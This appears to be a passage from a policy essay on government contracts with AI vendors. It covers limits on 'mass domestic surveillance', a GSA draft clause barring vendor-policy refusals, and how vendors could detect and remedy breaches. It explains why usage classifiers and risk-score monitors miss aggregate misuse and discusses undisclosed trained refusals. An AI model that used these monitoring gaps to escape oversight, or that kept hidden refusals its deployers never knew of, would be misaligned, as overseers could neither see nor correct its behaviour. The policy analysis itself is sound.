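Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. He was a rival writing on the day Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon, and his judgment of the design is too harsh. A vendor that runs its own classifiers can see at least some of how its model is used, which Anthropic could not. But the public has only OpenAI's description and selected passages of the contract, and no outsider has tested whether the safeguards catch prohibited uses.

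The exclusion of the NSA may be the most useful part for Section 702 data, because it is easy to check whether the NSA has an account. The exclusion does not cover the other three agencies that receive the data, because they are not part of the Pentagon. A restriction in one contract also does not automatically apply to another, such as OpenAI's May agreement to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

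### The draft clause for civil agencies

On March 6, 2026, GSA published for comment a nonbinding draft of a contract clause, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" (GSAR 552.239-7001). The clause would give the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would bar the system from refusing to produce an output or analysis on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, and it would override conflicting commercial terms. GSA extended the comment deadline to April 3.

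The draft would also protect government data, for example by restricting vendors from using it to train their models for other customers. This purpose limit on vendors is sensible, since they should not use a tax office's files to improve a commercial chatbot. But the same text would remove nearly every purpose limit that a vendor could place on the government.

An agency that used a model under this clause would still have to follow the Privacy Act and the tax code. But the agency decides what is lawful when it acts, and a court may not rule otherwise until much later, as in the IRS and DOGE cases. In the meantime, a vendor's refusal might be the only limit that still works, and the draft would remove it.

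But a vendor has no special ability to interpret the tax code. If a model refused to match addresses because its developer had misread the law, the agency would lose a lawful tool and could wait just as long for a correction. Agencies have good reason to want vendors to disclose what a model will refuse to do and to let agencies change those refusals.

### What "mass domestic surveillance" leaves out

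Each word in the phrase "mass domestic surveillance" narrows the restriction. "Mass" leaves out surveillance of one person or a small group, however thorough. "Domestic" suggests the target is inside the country, so the restriction may not cover a program aimed at foreigners abroad that also collects Americans' messages. "Surveillance" often means collecting information, so the restriction may not cover analysis of records an agency already holds or has bought.

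Government lawyers have legal grounds for reading "mass domestic surveillance" narrowly. The government treats Americans' messages in Section 702 data as incidental to collection aimed at foreigners. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines "electronic surveillance" by how the government acquires information, and buying data from a broker does not easily fit that definition. An official could therefore truthfully deny conducting mass domestic surveillance while a model searched Section 702 data and purchased data for Americans.

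Anthropic's restriction may have had the same gap. Its policy allowed the Pentagon to analyze foreign intelligence, and Section 702 data is foreign intelligence even when Americans appear in it. In the protest case, the analyst learns three names from messages the government collected lawfully. That is probably not "mass surveillance of Americans" on any ordinary reading.

The table applies both restrictions to five possible uses. The answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on either text.

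| Use of the model | Ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" | OpenAI's amended wording |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the organizers of one protest from intercepted messages | Probably allowed | Arguable, because the question is deliberate but the collection targeted foreigners |
| Labeling every intercepted message on arrival | Unclear | Probably allowed, if any monitoring of Americans is incidental |
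| Using purchased phone locations to trace everyone at a church | Probably banned if repeated widely | Probably banned |
| Following one American for months | Allowed | Probably banned, unless "consistent with applicable laws" permits surveillance that is otherwise lawful |
| Tracking foreign students in the United States | Allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI's wording covers more of these uses because it drops "mass" and mentions purchased data, but whether it applies depends on intent. An agency that buys phone location data for a whole city to look for one foreign spy could say that it did not intend to monitor anyone else. If a model read the whole dataset to find the spy, it would still process records of where a great many Americans spent the night.

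A better restriction would name the data and the action. For example, a contract could forbid using a model to search intercepted or purchased data for an American's identity, whether or not the analyst typed a name, unless an official outside the investigation had approved the search. A reviewer could check compliance from a full audit log without deciding what counts as "mass" or what the analyst intended. The restriction would also block some urgent searches unless the contract included an emergency exception, which would return the parties to negotiating over phone calls.

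### How a vendor would find out

On a classified network, a vendor may be unable to detect a breach of its use restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the usage policy for Claude as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means. Anthropic supplies the model, but the Pentagon or one of its contractors runs it, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts. The government version includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

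That leaves the vendor with indirect sources, such as a press report, a whistleblower, or documents released in a lawsuit. Justice Department lawyers missed the participants filter for years even though they could visit FBI offices, so a vendor with no right to visit would probably do worse.

A vendor that runs the service itself, as OpenAI says it does, can examine more of how its model is used. Its classifiers still have to judge purpose from text, which earlier experiments suggest they will often get wrong. They also tend to read one exchange at a time, while whether surveillance is "mass" depends on the total. In the earlier example of 20,000 questions a day, suppose one answer in 100 names three Americans. That makes 600 names a day, or about 150,000 in a year of 250 working days. No single exchange would look like mass surveillance, so the vendor would have to count names across all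 the exchanges to notice it.

Employees with security clearances could do this counting, but they could not freely report what they found. If the searches were classified, an engineer who discovered a breach might be unable to tell the company's chief executive, let alone the public. A contract could authorize them to report breaches to, for instance, the Pentagon's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees. It could also require monthly totals of the monitor's risk scores to be sent to the same recipients, which would reveal a change in use without revealing any prompt.

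A vendor can train a model to refuse certain uses even if it can't see the government's network, because the refusals are part of the model. But the government distrusts this kind of limit most. At the D.C. Circuit hearing, its lawyer Sharon Swingle warned of "red line" restrictions in the software that the government might not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An undisclosed refusal could endanger people who rely on the model. A vendor could meet this objection by listing every trained refusal before delivery and letting the Pentagon test them, as it already tests each new version of Claude. Once it knew about the refusals, the Pentagon might decide not to buy the model.

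### What a vendor could do about a breach

Even a vendor that proved a breach would have weak remedies. It could end the contract, but the government could keep running any model already on its own machines. Anthropic cannot shut down a copy of Claude deployed this way, so it could only withhold the next version. That threat would become stronger as the old model fell behind, perhaps over several months. A vendor that runs the service in the cloud could cut off access much sooner, so the Pentagon would see that vendor as a greater operational risk.

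A vendor can usually sue the government for money when it breaks a contract. But the vendor would have to show a loss, and it loses little when an agency pays the normal price and uses a model for a forbidden search. Courts seldom order an agency to carry out a contract in a particular way, and the government could argue that the evidence is too secret to use. The people under surveillance suffer most of the harm, but they are not parties to the contract and probably could not enforce it.

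Anthropic's position was even weaker because it did much of its work through other companies, which had agreed to its usage policy. Its first claim might have been against one of those partners, and that partner would have been reluctant to sue its own largest customer.

A government can also respond with more than a legal defense. In February, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and the orders of February 27 required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months after he declared it a risk. A vendor that tried to cut off an agency over a suspected breach would have to expect similar pressure.

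### Whether suppliers should set limits at all

Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. If each vendor wrote its own rules, the limits on government power would depend on which company had won a contract, and the next company might forbid uses that most voters want. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a more measured version of this argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

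This is a strong argument against a restriction that takes effect without warning during an operation, but a weaker one against a restriction that both sides sign in advance. A company that refuses to sell a service for one purpose does not forbid the government from pursuing it, because the government can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one of them.

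The ease of replacing a vendor also weakens the vendors' case. If eight other companies will accept "lawful operational use", one company's refusal may change how well a model analyzes Americans' data, but it won't prevent the analysis. A vendor's limit has a large effect only when its model is much better than the alternatives, which is also when the objection about unelected power is strongest.

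The argument for elected government also supports leaving these decisions to Congress more than to the Pentagon. Where Congress has not decided something, such as whether an agency may run a model over purchased location data, a contract allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the officials who want to use the model. Congress could settle such questions with a statute that requires searches to be logged and sets penalties that apply whichever company supplies the model. A vendor's restriction is a poor substitute for a statute because the vendor cannot see whether anyone obeys it and the next contract can leave it out.
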